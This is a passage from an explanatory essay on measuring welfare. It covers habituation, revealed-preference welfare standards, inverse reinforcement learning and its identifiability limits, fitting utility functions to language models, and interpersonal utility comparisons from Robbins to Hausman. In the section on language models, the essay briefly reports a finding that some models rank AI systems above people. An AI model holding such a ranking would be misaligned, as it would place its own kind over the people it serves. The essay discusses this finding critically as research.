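But Ben might be paying 30,000 a year in alimony, which would make him just as cautious without any habituation. Waiting would help to separate these explanations. If habituation is the cause, Ben's risk aversion should fall to 1.33 and Ana's should rise to 1.33 as both baselines approach 60. If alimony is the cause, Ben's should stay at 2. Even then, choices between gambles don't determine the zero or the unit of either person's utility. In the model, Ana's utility is ln 52.5 = 3.96 and Ben's is ln 30 = 3.40, but the helper can conclude that Ana is better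 off only by assuming that both utility curves have the same zero and unit.

Choices over time look more promising, because people who save or spend today are also choosing what they will be used to tomorrow. Let the baseline in the ratio model be last period's spending, so that

u_t = ln c_t − 0.6 ln c_(t-1).

Suppose Ana has a sum of money to divide between two periods, earns no interest, and counts next period's utility half as much as this period's. If she foresees habituation, she maximises

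ln c_1 − 0.6 ln c_0 + 0.5 (ln c_2 − 0.6 ln c_1) = 0.7 ln c_1 + 0.5 ln c_2 − 0.6 ln c_0.

The last term is already fixed. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the money in proportion to the weights, so she spends 0.7 / 1.2, or 58%, now. Someone who never habituates and multiplies next period's utility by 0.71 has weights of 1 and 0.71, so she spends 1 / 1.71 now, which is also 58%. The two would make the same choice with any sum of money. Someone who discounts by 0.5 would spend 67% now if she never habituated, and also if she habituated without foreseeing it.

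The two women have identical savings records, but a helper who regards impatience as an error and wants to count both periods equally should advise them differently. The woman who never habituates should spend 50% now. Ana does habituate, so high spending now would reduce her enjoyment in the next period. Her weights become 0.4 and 1, and she should spend only 29% now.

A longer plan contains more information. Over three periods, Ana's weights are 0.7, 0.35 and 0.25. The second is half the first, but the third is 71% of the second. Without habituation, a constant discount rate would make the weights fall by the same proportion each period. The helper could therefore detect Ana's habituation by assuming that discount rates are constant, though a person without habituation whose patience varies could produce the same pattern. Choices over a long life give less evidence of habituation, because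 it multiplies every weight except the last by the same 0.7 and so does not change how money is divided among the earlier periods.

### The measuring stick

Suppose Ben swaps his Monday shift for a Tuesday shift, then the Tuesday shift for a Wednesday shift, then the Wednesday shift for his original Monday shift. He may have no consistent ranking of shifts, or he may enjoy swapping. If utility can depend on the whole history of his swaps, some utility function fits whatever he does, so we learn nothing by calling him a utility maximiser.

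If he instead pays a colleague 20 for each swap, after three swaps he has his original shift back and 60 less. Either he has no consistent ranking of shifts or he doesn't mind losing money. If we are confident that he does mind, we can conclude that his ranking is inconsistent. Money is useful here because payments add up and, other things being equal, people want more of it. Since we already know its value to him, we can use the amount he would pay for a swap to measure how much he wants it.

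To compare people by what they would pay, the helper has to know what money is worth to each of them, not just that more is better. Suppose Ana and Ben would each pay at most 1,000 a year for the same improvement to their commute. The improvement is worth the same to both in the ratio model, but more to Ben in the subtractive model, because losing 1,000 lowers his utility more. What money is worth to each of them depends on the baselines whose effect the helper is trying to measure.

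Chances of winning a lottery and minutes of experience can also serve as units of measurement, but they have the same limitation. An extra minute is a poor common unit for two people if one of them enjoys her time more.

### Respecting choices that conflict

People sometimes reverse a choice between two options when the setting changes. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose a way to evaluate welfare without deciding which choice is the true one. Roughly, option x is unambiguously chosen over y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

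Suppose Ben is choosing a pension plan and never picks plan B when plan A is available, however the form is laid out. By this standard, A is better for him. Between B and C he picks whichever the form lists first, so the standard doesn't rank those two. Bernheim and Rangel show that, under weak assumptions, such rankings never form a cycle. They also show that no other standard can make finer distinctions without sometimes overruling a person's choices.

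A standard that never overrules people's choices treats their consistent mistakes as good choices. If Ana ignores habituation no matter how the employer presents the offer, she will always take the night job, and the standard will rank that job above her old one.

Sunstein (2020), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, would give less weight to such a choice. He argues that regulators should presume in favour of people's choices about their own lives only if those choices are adequately informed and sufficiently free of bias. Even then, the presumption can be rebutted, because the ends people choose might make their lives go less well. This gives a reason to discount Ana's choice of the night job if she was misinformed, but her choices can't show that she was. That evidence must come from elsewhere, such as surveys of people who have already had a large raise.

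### Combining choices with reported feelings

*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* (Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky, 2024) takes up the problem of the grandmother's cake with an example from Kőszegi and Rabin. Norma has to divide some money between herself and a friend. She always splits it equally because she would feel guilty about leaving her friend with nothing, but she secretly longs for someone else to make the decision and give her all the money.

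The helper can't discover this by asking Norma whether she would like a stranger to decide. If she handed the decision to a stranger who was sure to give her everything, she would still be responsible for the result, so she declines. Researchers often use choices of this kind to infer welfare. If someone takes $2 rather than face a decision that would earn her $3, they infer that having to decide makes her worse off by an amount worth $1. Bernheim and colleagues show the general problem by letting U(X, x) be a person's utility when she picks option x from a set X. Adding any quantity W(X), which depends only on the set, leaves all her choices from that set unchanged, so those choices can't show whether she would be better off facing a different set. In the ratio model, choices don't reveal a ln r for the same reason.

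Self-reports can reflect Norma's guilt, but Bernheim and colleagues object to relying on a single question about happiness. They imagine a man, Norman, whose state is 3 for hunger and 6 for tiredness, where higher numbers are better. He might answer 4 when asked how happy he is and 5 when asked how satisfied he is, simply because the two words lead him to weigh hunger and tiredness differently. Using the word "happy" does not make the resulting weights the right ones for measuring his welfare.

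Their solution uses reports to describe feelings and choices to weigh them. It has three steps:

1. Ask people what feelings they expect from each option.
2. Estimate from their choices how much weight they give to each feeling.
3. Ask about the same feelings in situations that somebody else imposes on them, and apply the weights.

In an online experiment, 2,365 people chose between two ways of dividing money with a partner. The more equal split gave the participant $2 and the partner between $0.50 and $2. The less equal split gave the participant between $2.50 and $4 and the partner nothing. In other rounds, a computer imposed one of these splits. After each round, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction.

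Raising an option's satisfaction rating from the bottom of the scale to the top, with the other ratings held constant, made people 39 percentage points more likely to choose it. The same increase made them 31 points more likely to choose it for happiness and 28 for financial satisfaction, but 13 points less likely for guilt and 10 for a sense of unfairness. If people had cared only about happiness and satisfaction, the other ratings would not have helped predict their choices. The result held after correcting for errors in the ratings.

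Using these weights, Bernheim and colleagues found that people were better off with a given division if the computer imposed it, without mentioning an alternative, than if they chose it themselves. The difference was larger for the less equal divisions, which people felt guilty about choosing. Choices therefore exaggerate how much people would gain from being assigned the more equal division. In some cases, people would choose to share but would be better off if someone else decided that they shouldn't.

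Bernheim and colleagues also surveyed people about larger decisions. Respondents said that unpleasant emotions made them put off decisions about their finances, health and careers, and that they would make better financial decisions if they spent more time planning. The problem therefore extends beyond games for a few dollars, although these answers don't show how large it is elsewhere.

The method assumes that people value only states of mind for their own sake, which anyone persuaded by Nozick's experience machine will reject. It also needs a benchmark to express welfare in dollars. Bernheim and colleagues use payments that the computer assigns to the participant while the partner gets nothing. In an earlier version of the paper, they estimate that an extra dollar is worth 0.46 on average in the units of their model, with a standard deviation of 0.3 across participants. Evidently, either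 a dollar was worth much more to some participants than to others, or some participants used a wider range of the rating scales.

The helper could try the same method on Ana and Ben. Their ratings might show that 60,000 feels different to each of them, which their gambles could not. But Ben may be a stricter marker than Ana, and choices can't settle whether he is. If he gives every feeling a lower number, his choices will imply a larger weight per point, but they still won't show whether his points mean more than Ana's.

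The weights also depend on how people expect to feel. When Bernheim and colleagues asked some participants to rate present and future feelings separately, the answers were almost identical, which is unsurprising for a bonus of a few dollars. But a salary lasts for years, and people predicting how it will feel are likely to overlook that they will get used to it. For a decision like Ana's night job, the helper would get better ratings from people who have worked nights on a doubled salary for five years.

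## Algorithms that infer utility from behaviour

Computer scientists have automated the step from choices to utility. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and a program learns by trial and error how to collect them. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, a program starts from a record of what someone did and searches for rewards that would make that behaviour sensible.

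Suppose Ana walks to work along the river, although the main road is five minutes shorter. If each minute of walking lowers her reward by one unit, the river must be worth at least 5 units to her. One week a diversion makes the river path fifteen minutes longer than the road, and she takes the road. The river is therefore worth between 5 and 15 units, and her choices on mornings with other diversions would narrow the range.

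A program that only copies Ana's route fails when circumstances change. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a simulation in which researchers disabled two legs of a four-legged robot. A program trained to imitate an expert's movements then failed completely, while one that had inferred the expert's rewards developed a new way of crawling. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The inferred rewards improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Economists have used nearly the same mathematics since the 1980s to predict how people would respond to new policies.

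### The noisy chooser

People don't always make the same choice in the same circumstances. Most programs allow for this by assuming that the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(b u). Here u is the option's utility, and b, which researchers call the rationality parameter, measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If b is 0, choices are random, and as b grows the person comes closer to always choosing the best. For two options A and B,

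P(A) / P(B) = exp(b(u_A − u_B)).

Suppose Ana chooses A three times as often as B, so b(u_A − u_B) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. She may be choosing carefully but care little about the outcome, with b = 5.5 and a utility difference of 0.2, or choosing carelessly but care a lot, with b = 1 and a difference of 1.1. Her choices would follow the same pattern in both cases, so the program couldn't tell them apart however long it watched. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same problem in competitive games, where multiplying the rewards and the noise by the same number leaves the players' behaviour unchanged.

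If Ben chooses A nine times in ten, his product is ln 9 = 2.20, twice Ana's. A program that gives them both the same b will infer that Ben cares twice as much as Ana about the choice, though he may care only as much as she does and choose more carefully, with a b twice as large.

According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods still require the designer to set b. In its experiments with simulated choosers, setting b slightly too low did less damage than setting it slightly too high. This makes sense, because when b is too high, the program overestimates how carefully someone chooses and has to treat her mistakes as preferences.

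The time people take to decide can help algorithms infer how strong their preferences are. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a psychological model in which evidence accumulates in favour of the better option until it reaches a threshold. Evidence accumulates faster when the preference is stronger, and more cautious people have higher thresholds. In models of this kind, if two people's evidence is equally noisy but one is twice as cautious and cares half as much, that person makes the same choices as the other but takes four times as long. Response times take almost no effort to collect, as *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) points out, but they can mislead. If someone is slow to decide because they read slowly, a program may wrongly conclude that they hardly care.

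The cause of the noise also matters. Rawat and Rust explain that economists usually attribute it to things the chooser knows and the observer doesn't, whereas some computer scientists treat it as error. Suppose Ana picks B one time in four. If she does so because it is raining on those days, B is better for her then, but if she picks it by mistake, it is worse. The formula fits both cases equally well, but a helper who wants to improve her life should correct her choice only if it was a mistake.

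### Phantom rewards

Even with the correct b, the program can get the timing of rewards wrong. Suppose it adds 10 to Ana's reward when she enters a park on her way to work and subtracts 10 when she leaves. Every walk that ends at her office has the same total as before, so these changes don't affect which walk is best. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour determines rewards only up to adjustments of this kind, and only for situations that actually arise.

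The error does no harm until the environment changes. If the council opens a new gate for which the program has learned no charge, the program will predict that Ana walks in and out of the park all day. Observing people in several environments can correct the error. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, apart from a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently. But the proof assumes that the observer knows how the person turns rewards into choices.

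### Splitting behaviour into goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R, which gives the value of each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skills, biases and blunders. A policy π states what the person would do in every possible situation, so

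p(R) = π.

To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. They prove that π still doesn't determine R. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore R and output π.

Take the smoker who buys a packet every morning. A sensible account of her might be that she values both her health and the pleasure of smoking, and tends to give in to cravings. Three much stranger accounts fit everything she does equally well:

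- She has no goals. R is 0 everywhere, and her planner just produces her habits.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only goal is to do exactly what she does. R is 1 for the action she takes in each situation and 0 for every other action.
- She is perfectly irrational. R is −1 for the action she takes and 0 for the others, and she always picks the worst option.

We can also reverse the sensible account and suppose that she values illness and discomfort, but her planner pursues the opposite of every goal. More observation can't rule out any of these accounts, since the observer already knows everything she would do. Acting on the wrong one could be disastrous. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

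Scientists often have many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner p and a reward function R by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both. Applying p to R gives the agent's policy π, so the description of a pair that fits can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. Each of the three strange accounts consists of π and a few extra lines of code, so they are about as simple as any account that fits can be.

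The sensible account is probably longer, because it has to state how strong each bias is in each situation, which π alone doesn't determine. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account would have to include the size of each effect. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. The problem raised by the reversed account doesn't depend on it, because that account is only two minus signs longer than the sensible one. Preferring accounts that are quick to run as well as short doesn't help either.

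The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the right account is a single symbol, but they would have to know the right account first.

Nobody believes that the smoker is trying to fall ill and failing, but her behaviour alone doesn't rule this out. We also need a premise, for example that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions. They infer that people must share many of them, because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. The better-than-chance premise rules out the reversed account, but it is too weak to settle whether the smoker gives in to temptation or has knowingly accepted the risk.

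### Building in known biases

One reply is to describe people's biases in advance and let the program work out the rest. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and for temptation. In their model of temptation, a reward d days away can count for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, which is worth $55 to her today. But she prefers $110 in 31 days, worth $3.44 today, to $100 in 30 days, worth $3.23. She may therefore set out for one place but stop at a more tempting one on the way.

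In one example from Evans and colleagues, a simulated diner goes to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A program that allows only for noise in her choices infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their program also allows for temptation, and cautiously concludes that she prefers the café, with a probability of 0.59. When the researchers showed 120 people similar walks by a diner who had previously favoured the café, temptation was their favourite explanation too. The program therefore builds in some of the assumptions people make about one another, though the agreement doesn't show that those assumptions are true.

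Later work has extended this approach to attention. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, simulated a driver who tended to overlook ice. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the driver sees everything, so it could explain the driver's routes only by assigning a reward to driving on ice. Even then, the fit was poor. The driver crossed each of two icy patches about equally often, while the routes the algorithm produced mostly crossed the first patch and sometimes never reached the destination.

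Banerjee and colleagues' own program estimated what drivers overlooked. It recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers from about 12 minutes of driving each, in traffic scenes recorded on real roads. But the researchers gave it the drivers' rewards, which are half of what Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has to infer, and they haven't yet tested it on human drivers.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what they like. It assumes their estimates of the rewards approach the true rewards over time. This seems reasonable for someone trying restaurants in a new town, but it is less reasonable for Ana in her first year on 60,000, because habituation may be changing how rewarding the money is while she learns.

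### Learning the biases from data

If researchers don't know which biases people have, a program could try to learn them. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that learning a model of how people plan could work better than assuming the wrong one. But the learned model had to be flexible, which made it less exact, and the loss of accuracy was much larger than the benefit. The paper recommends something between learning everything and assuming everything.

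*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) found that, under certain conditions, a slightly wrong model of a person's biases leads to only slightly wrong inferred rewards, both in simulations and with real people's demonstrations. This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann, because the strange accounts they describe are very far from the sensible one.

A bias can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of someone standing near a hole, with rewards of different sizes beyond it. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the observer can't tell which one is, but an optimist heads for the larger reward despite the risk of falling in.

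The hardest biases to detect are those that affect behaviour in the same way as a difference in the world. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove this for simulated people who choose repeatedly between options and learn from the results. Suppose half of a café's meals are good, and a diner mistakes one bad meal in five for a good one. To her, 60% of the meals seem good. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner at a café where 60% of the meals are good. An observer who sees only where people eat can't tell the two diners apart, no matter how long the record is. In simulations of such pairs, the best classifiers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing.

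Biechy and colleagues show that experiments can expose a different bias, confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes a favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased person gives it up, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, about 16 to 27 rounds separated the two types almost completely. The test can fail for a diner whose misperceptions don't depend on her beliefs. The researchers also admit that it would be intolerable in real life, and they would prohibit fabricated outcomes. They haven't tested it on people, who might stop choosing an option out of annoyance.

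### Speech and other evidence

It would often be easier for an algorithm to ask for the information it needs. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee might concentrate on not spilling it and forget about the laptop underneath. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot asks for more demonstrations that pay attention to particular features. It then assumes that the person was careful about those features and careless about the rest, so it uses a high b for the features it asked about and a low b for the others.

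*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models trained on people's preferences between pairs of answers. It lowers b for judgements that are likely to be biased, so they affect the inferred rewards less. *MAVRL* (2026) combines comparisons, demonstrations and occasions when a person stops the program. But its feedback comes from simulated people who follow rules like the noisy-choice formula, so the results don't show how well the method works with real people.

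Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem also applies to speech, because talking is behaviour. A complete policy includes everything the smoker would say if asked whether she wanted to quit. The reversed account fits her answers as long as its planner also makes her say the opposite of what she wants. Inferring her wishes from her answers therefore still requires an assumption, but a more believable one. Most of us are more confident that people usually tell the truth about simple wishes than that they always act on them.

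Another possible approach is to look inside the decision process. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who bets on a strong hand. She may want the money and be judging her chances by the cards. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing to him, and wrongly think he has the better hand because he seems confident. A single bet fits both explanations. If we could read her algorithm and saw that it calculated the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted to win. But we would have to know that the part labelled "cards" represents the cards, and the parts of a human brain have no labels.

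### Living with partial knowledge

The remaining option is to keep every reward function that fits some plausible assumptions and rely only on conclusions they all support. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) holds that some ambiguity will always remain, except possibly in very narrow domains. Rawat and Rust note that some predictions are still secure because they are the same for all the reward functions that fit.

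For example, suppose the program has inferred only that the river is worth between 5 and 15 extra minutes of travel to Ana. That is enough to predict that she will take the river path if it is three minutes longer than the road, and the road if the path is twenty minutes longer. But the path is usually five minutes longer, so if it closed, she could lose the equivalent of anything from 0 to 10 minutes. Someone deciding whether to pay for repairs needs to know how large that loss is.

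Even a perfect answer would measure decision utility, which can differ from welfare because people choose for reasons other than their own good. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that no utility function fully captures human motivation, because people act for reasons and use concepts that a single number leaves out. If Ana takes the river path because she promised to feed a neighbour's ducks, the program will combine the value of keeping the promise with the value of the view.

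### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers now also fit utility functions to the choices of AI systems. In the 2025 paper *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked about each selected pair 20 times, requiring an answer of A or B and reversing the options half the time, and recorded how often the models chose each outcome.

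They then gave every outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), and chose the values that best matched the answers under the formula

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ turns a number into a probability by means of the bell curve. This is another model of a noisy chooser, with a separate amount of noise for each outcome. To test the fit, the researchers used the utilities to predict choices they had held back. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the predictions were right 92.0% of the time. For a program that answered at random they were right 50.3% of the time.

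More capable models were more consistent. Among the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the fitted utilities from the internal activity of larger models, but could hardly do so for the smallest. This suggests that something like the ranking exists inside the larger models and isn't just a summary of their answers.

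They conclude that the models have values in the sense used in decision theory. That may matter a lot for safety, since some of the rankings put AI systems above people. But the 92% measures how well one set of numbers predicts a model's choices, and many things without welfare would score as high. A ten-line program that always picks the outcome with the longer description would score close to 100%. So might a language model that consistently imitated a character from its training data, whatever the model itself was like.

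The numbers don't measure how good anything is for the model either. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for utilities derived from people's choices. An outcome with a utility of −0.7 therefore need not be bad for the model, and we can't compare a gap of 1 on its scale with a gap of 1 on Ana's.

People's choices are evidence of their welfare because we have other reasons to think that people feel things and often choose what they expect to enjoy. Even so, their choices don't always match their welfare, as the case of the amnesic patient with two toasters shows. But it is disputed whether a language model experiences anything when it chooses. A consistent ranking doesn't settle this, because we would expect one from a system that has learned to give consistent answers, whether or not it has feelings.

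## Comparing people who are used to different things

Suppose a helper can give a sum of 1,000 to either Ana or Ben, and has inferred a cardinal utility scale for each of them from their choices between gambles. The money would move Ana from 0.50 to 0.51 on her scale and Ben from 0.50 to 0.52 on his. These numbers don't show who would gain more, because each scale has its own arbitrary unit. Dividing all Ben's numbers by four would predict the same choices, but would change his gain from twice Ana's to half of hers, 0.005.

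Rankings alone help even less. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, imagines choosing between x and y for five kindergarten children, four of whom prefer x. He would pick x because the majority prefers it. He then learns that under x those four can each choose 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, while the fifth child has a fatal illness that doctors will treat only under y. Pearce now prefers y, as almost anyone would, even though none of the children's rankings have changed.

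### Robbins and the Brahmin

*The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016) begins with a passage in which Jevons supposes that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible to feeling as another. If every feeling differed in the same ratio, he wrote, we could never discover the difference. The two people would make the same choices.

In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) retells how an official in India tried to explain Bentham's system to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it could not be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view but could not see how observation would prove the man wrong. He concluded that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction is an ethical choice, not a scientific finding.

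Robbins did not want governments to stop comparing people. He called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, he explained in 1981 that he had only meant to clarify the normative status of comparisons, which he considered useful and necessary. The economist Kenneth Arrow went further, writing in 1951 that comparing utilities between people "has no meaning" (quoted in *Quantifying Inefficiency*, 2024).

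Ng replies with an example in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. You would rather be bitten by a harmless ant than thrown into a pool of boiling water, and most people would agree that this preference is at least a hundred times as strong as someone else's preference for not being bitten by the ant. Anyone who finds such comparisons between people meaningless has to reject this one too. The example doesn't show how to prove such a claim, which is what Robbins wanted to know, and it doesn't help with a case as close as Ana and Ben's. But it suggests that we make some comparisons with as much confidence as we have in most things.

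### Similar people and exchanged places

The economist John Harsanyi defended these comparisons by appealing to human similarity. He argued that if two people are alike in every observable way, we have no reason to suppose a hidden difference in how they feel. If they differ in upbringing or taste, we should allow for that and then assume that they react alike. We rely on much the same reasoning when we believe that other people have minds.

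This is a good reason to ignore the possibility of a mind that feels a thousand times more. But Ana and Ben differ in a way the helper can observe. Similarity implies that Ana would feel as Ben does if she had lived his life, but the helper still has to know how much a past like his changes what a person feels.

Harsanyi also asked how an impartial person would choose between two ways of running a society if she had an equal chance of becoming each of its members. She must imagine having their tastes as well as their incomes. If she maximises her expected utility, she will choose the one with the higher average utility. To decide who should get the 1,000, she imagines having an even chance of being Ana or Ben, and compares her expected utility if Ana has the money with her expected utility if Ben has it.

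Her answer depends on how she would rank being Ana against being Ben. One observer might dread disappointment so much that she would rather be Ana on 40,000 than Ben on 60,000, while another would take the larger income. Harsanyi assumed that everyone in this position would have the same preferences. In *Fair Utilitarianism*, Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) describe this assumption as much disputed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objected in 1995 that even a complete theory of psychology would not produce agreement, because it might explain how upbringing shapes people's wants but not whether one person's wants are better satisfied than another's.

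### Do gambles measure welfare?

Harsanyi's best-known argument is a theorem from 1955. Suppose that each person's choices between lotteries meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, that society's choices meet them too, and that society prefers whatever everyone prefers. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

S = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't supply the weights, so the helper still has to find them by comparing people. Harsanyi believed he had given Bentham's utilitarianism a modern foundation, but Sen and others disagreed, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe.

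Sen objects that each person's utility function, U, represents only their choices between lotteries. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, explains that, for Sen, such utilities are ordinal, whereas utilitarianism needs cardinal ones. If Ana ranks lotteries by their expected utility, E, ranking them by e^E gives the same order. Economists prefer E because it is convenient, and her choices don't show that equal steps in U are equal steps in welfare.

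Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* by questioning whether "well-being" already has a precise quantitative meaning. If it doesn't, Harsanyi could use gambles to give it one, and there would be no separate quantity for him to get wrong. This reply is strong if only gambles can give amounts of welfare a meaning, but weaker if the length of experiences can do so too, as Kahneman and colleagues proposed, because the two methods might disagree.

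Dietrich (2026), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, sides with Sen and proposes a different measure. Suppose Ana prefers 60,000 for certain to an even chance of 30,000 or 90,000. Four explanations fit the same utility curve. Each extra thousand may do her less good than the one before. Each may do her the same good, but she dislikes taking risks with her welfare. She may both gain less from each extra thousand and dislike such risks. Or each extra thousand may even do her more good than the last, but her dislike of risk is strong enough to outweigh this.

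To separate welfare from attitudes to risk, Dietrich assumes that a person's attitude to risks in welfare is the same at every level of welfare. If an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good for Ana as 1.4 for certain, an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as 2.4. It follows that welfare W and gamble utility U are related by

W = ln(ρU + 1) / ρ,

where ρ is negative for people who dislike risks in welfare, and W = U if ρ is 0. If situations can also be arbitrarily good or bad, then for most standard utility curves Ana's gambles determine everything about W except its zero and its unit.

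Suppose Ana's relative risk aversion is 2 at every income. Her gamble utility is then −1/c, where c is her income, so the step from 30,000 to 60,000 is twice as large as the step from 60,000 to 120,000. In Dietrich's measure, W, the two steps are equal, because for anyone with constant relative risk aversion, W is a multiple of the logarithm of income, plus a constant, however cautious the person is.

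This changes what Harsanyi's sum means. Suppose two people share this curve and have comparable scales, but one lives on 30,000 and the other on 60,000. An extra 1,000 adds about twice as much W for the poorer person, but about four times as much U. Adding up U therefore gives extra weight to gains for people who are worse off. This view is called prioritarianism, but Harsanyi meant to defend utilitarianism.

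The proposal depends on assumptions about welfare that choices can't test. One of them, that situations can be arbitrarily good or bad, is hard to reconcile with Rayo and Becker's point that a finite brain has a highest and a lowest level of happiness. Dietrich's measure also doesn't make Ana's scale comparable with Ben's. To compare them, he considers assuming that everyone at a poverty line has the same welfare and would gain the same amount from a little extra, on the idea that people in misery are all alike. He accepts that this is questionable. If people get used to their incomes, sudden poverty may feel worse to someone like Ben, who is used to 120,000, than to someone who has always been poor.

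Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, define comparability without referring to feelings. They call utilities comparable if some common kind of transfer adds the same amount to each person's utility, whatever the starting point. In the ratio model, a 10% raise adds 0.095 to Ana's utility and to Ben's, so percentage raises could serve as the unit. They also show that three well-known methods amount to adding up comparable utilities and differ only in the unit. These are Harsanyi's sum, a sum in which everyone's scale runs from 0 to 1, and a method named after John Nash that multiplies people's gains.

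People's preferences may not settle which unit to use. Caradonna and Raines's test for comparability is also easy to pass. If Ana cares only about her own income and Ben only about his, any two smoothly rising utility functions are comparable, because a transfer can give Ana one sum and Ben another. They don't claim that these utilities measure what anyone feels.

### The smallest noticeable step

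Edgeworth proposed measuring pleasure in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. Such a unit is possible because people can't detect very small changes. In Ng's example, someone who likes two spoons of sugar in her coffee can't tell 2 spoons from 1.9999. Edgeworth took it as "a first principle incapable of proof" that these smallest noticeable increases are equal for everyone.

Ng derives this from another principle, which is roughly that society is better off if at least half the people become noticeably better off and nobody becomes noticeably worse off. Suppose two of four people gain just under one noticeable step and the other two lose just under one. Under the principle, slightly larger gains would make society better off, and slightly larger losses would make it worse off. At the borderline, society must be equally well off before and after.

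Now make two such changes in a row:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change makes society better or worse off, so a gain of two steps for one person balances a loss of two steps for another. The same holds for any pair of people, which makes social welfare a simple sum of everyone's steps.

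The principle is stronger than it sounds, because it rules out the possibility that worried Jevons. Someone who thinks that each of Ana's noticeable steps contains twice as much feeling as each of Ben's would not agree that a gain Ben can barely notice outweighs a loss slightly too small for Ana to notice. Also, a person who distinguishes forty levels of pain where another distinguishes twenty might be paying closer attention, rather than be able to suffer twice as much.

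### From worst to best

Hausman argued that people who equate welfare with the satisfaction of preferences can compare two people only by how well each is doing by their own preferences. If preferences only rank outcomes, we can say only that someone has the best thing on her list, the worst thing, or something in between. Counting the options above and below doesn't help, since there is no single right way to divide the possibilities into options. But if her preferences also have strengths, with an upper and a lower limit, we can use the zero-one rule, which sets her worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, to see how far up she is.

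Other writers had defended the rule as fair, but Hausman's argument doesn't depend on fairness. Someone at the bottom of her ranking has none of her preferences satisfied, so nobody can have less preference satisfaction than she does. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings and we still think one is worse off, we must be judging by something other than preference satisfaction.

The ends of the scale are the best and worst outcomes a person can conceive of, not those available to them. If Ana reads a novel about a life more blissful than any she had imagined, her own life is now further from the top, and by the zero-one rule she is worse off. Hausman accepts that this clashes with how we ordinarily judge people's lives, and he doesn't recommend the rule as a moral guide. He concludes that welfare can't be the satisfaction of preferences, because the only way to compare people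 on that view gives answers we don't believe.

The rule also fails if some people can feel more than others. Suppose Mia and Leo are both in pain, there is one dose of painkiller, and we somehow know how strong their feelings are in a common unit.

| | Mia | Leo |
|---|---|---|
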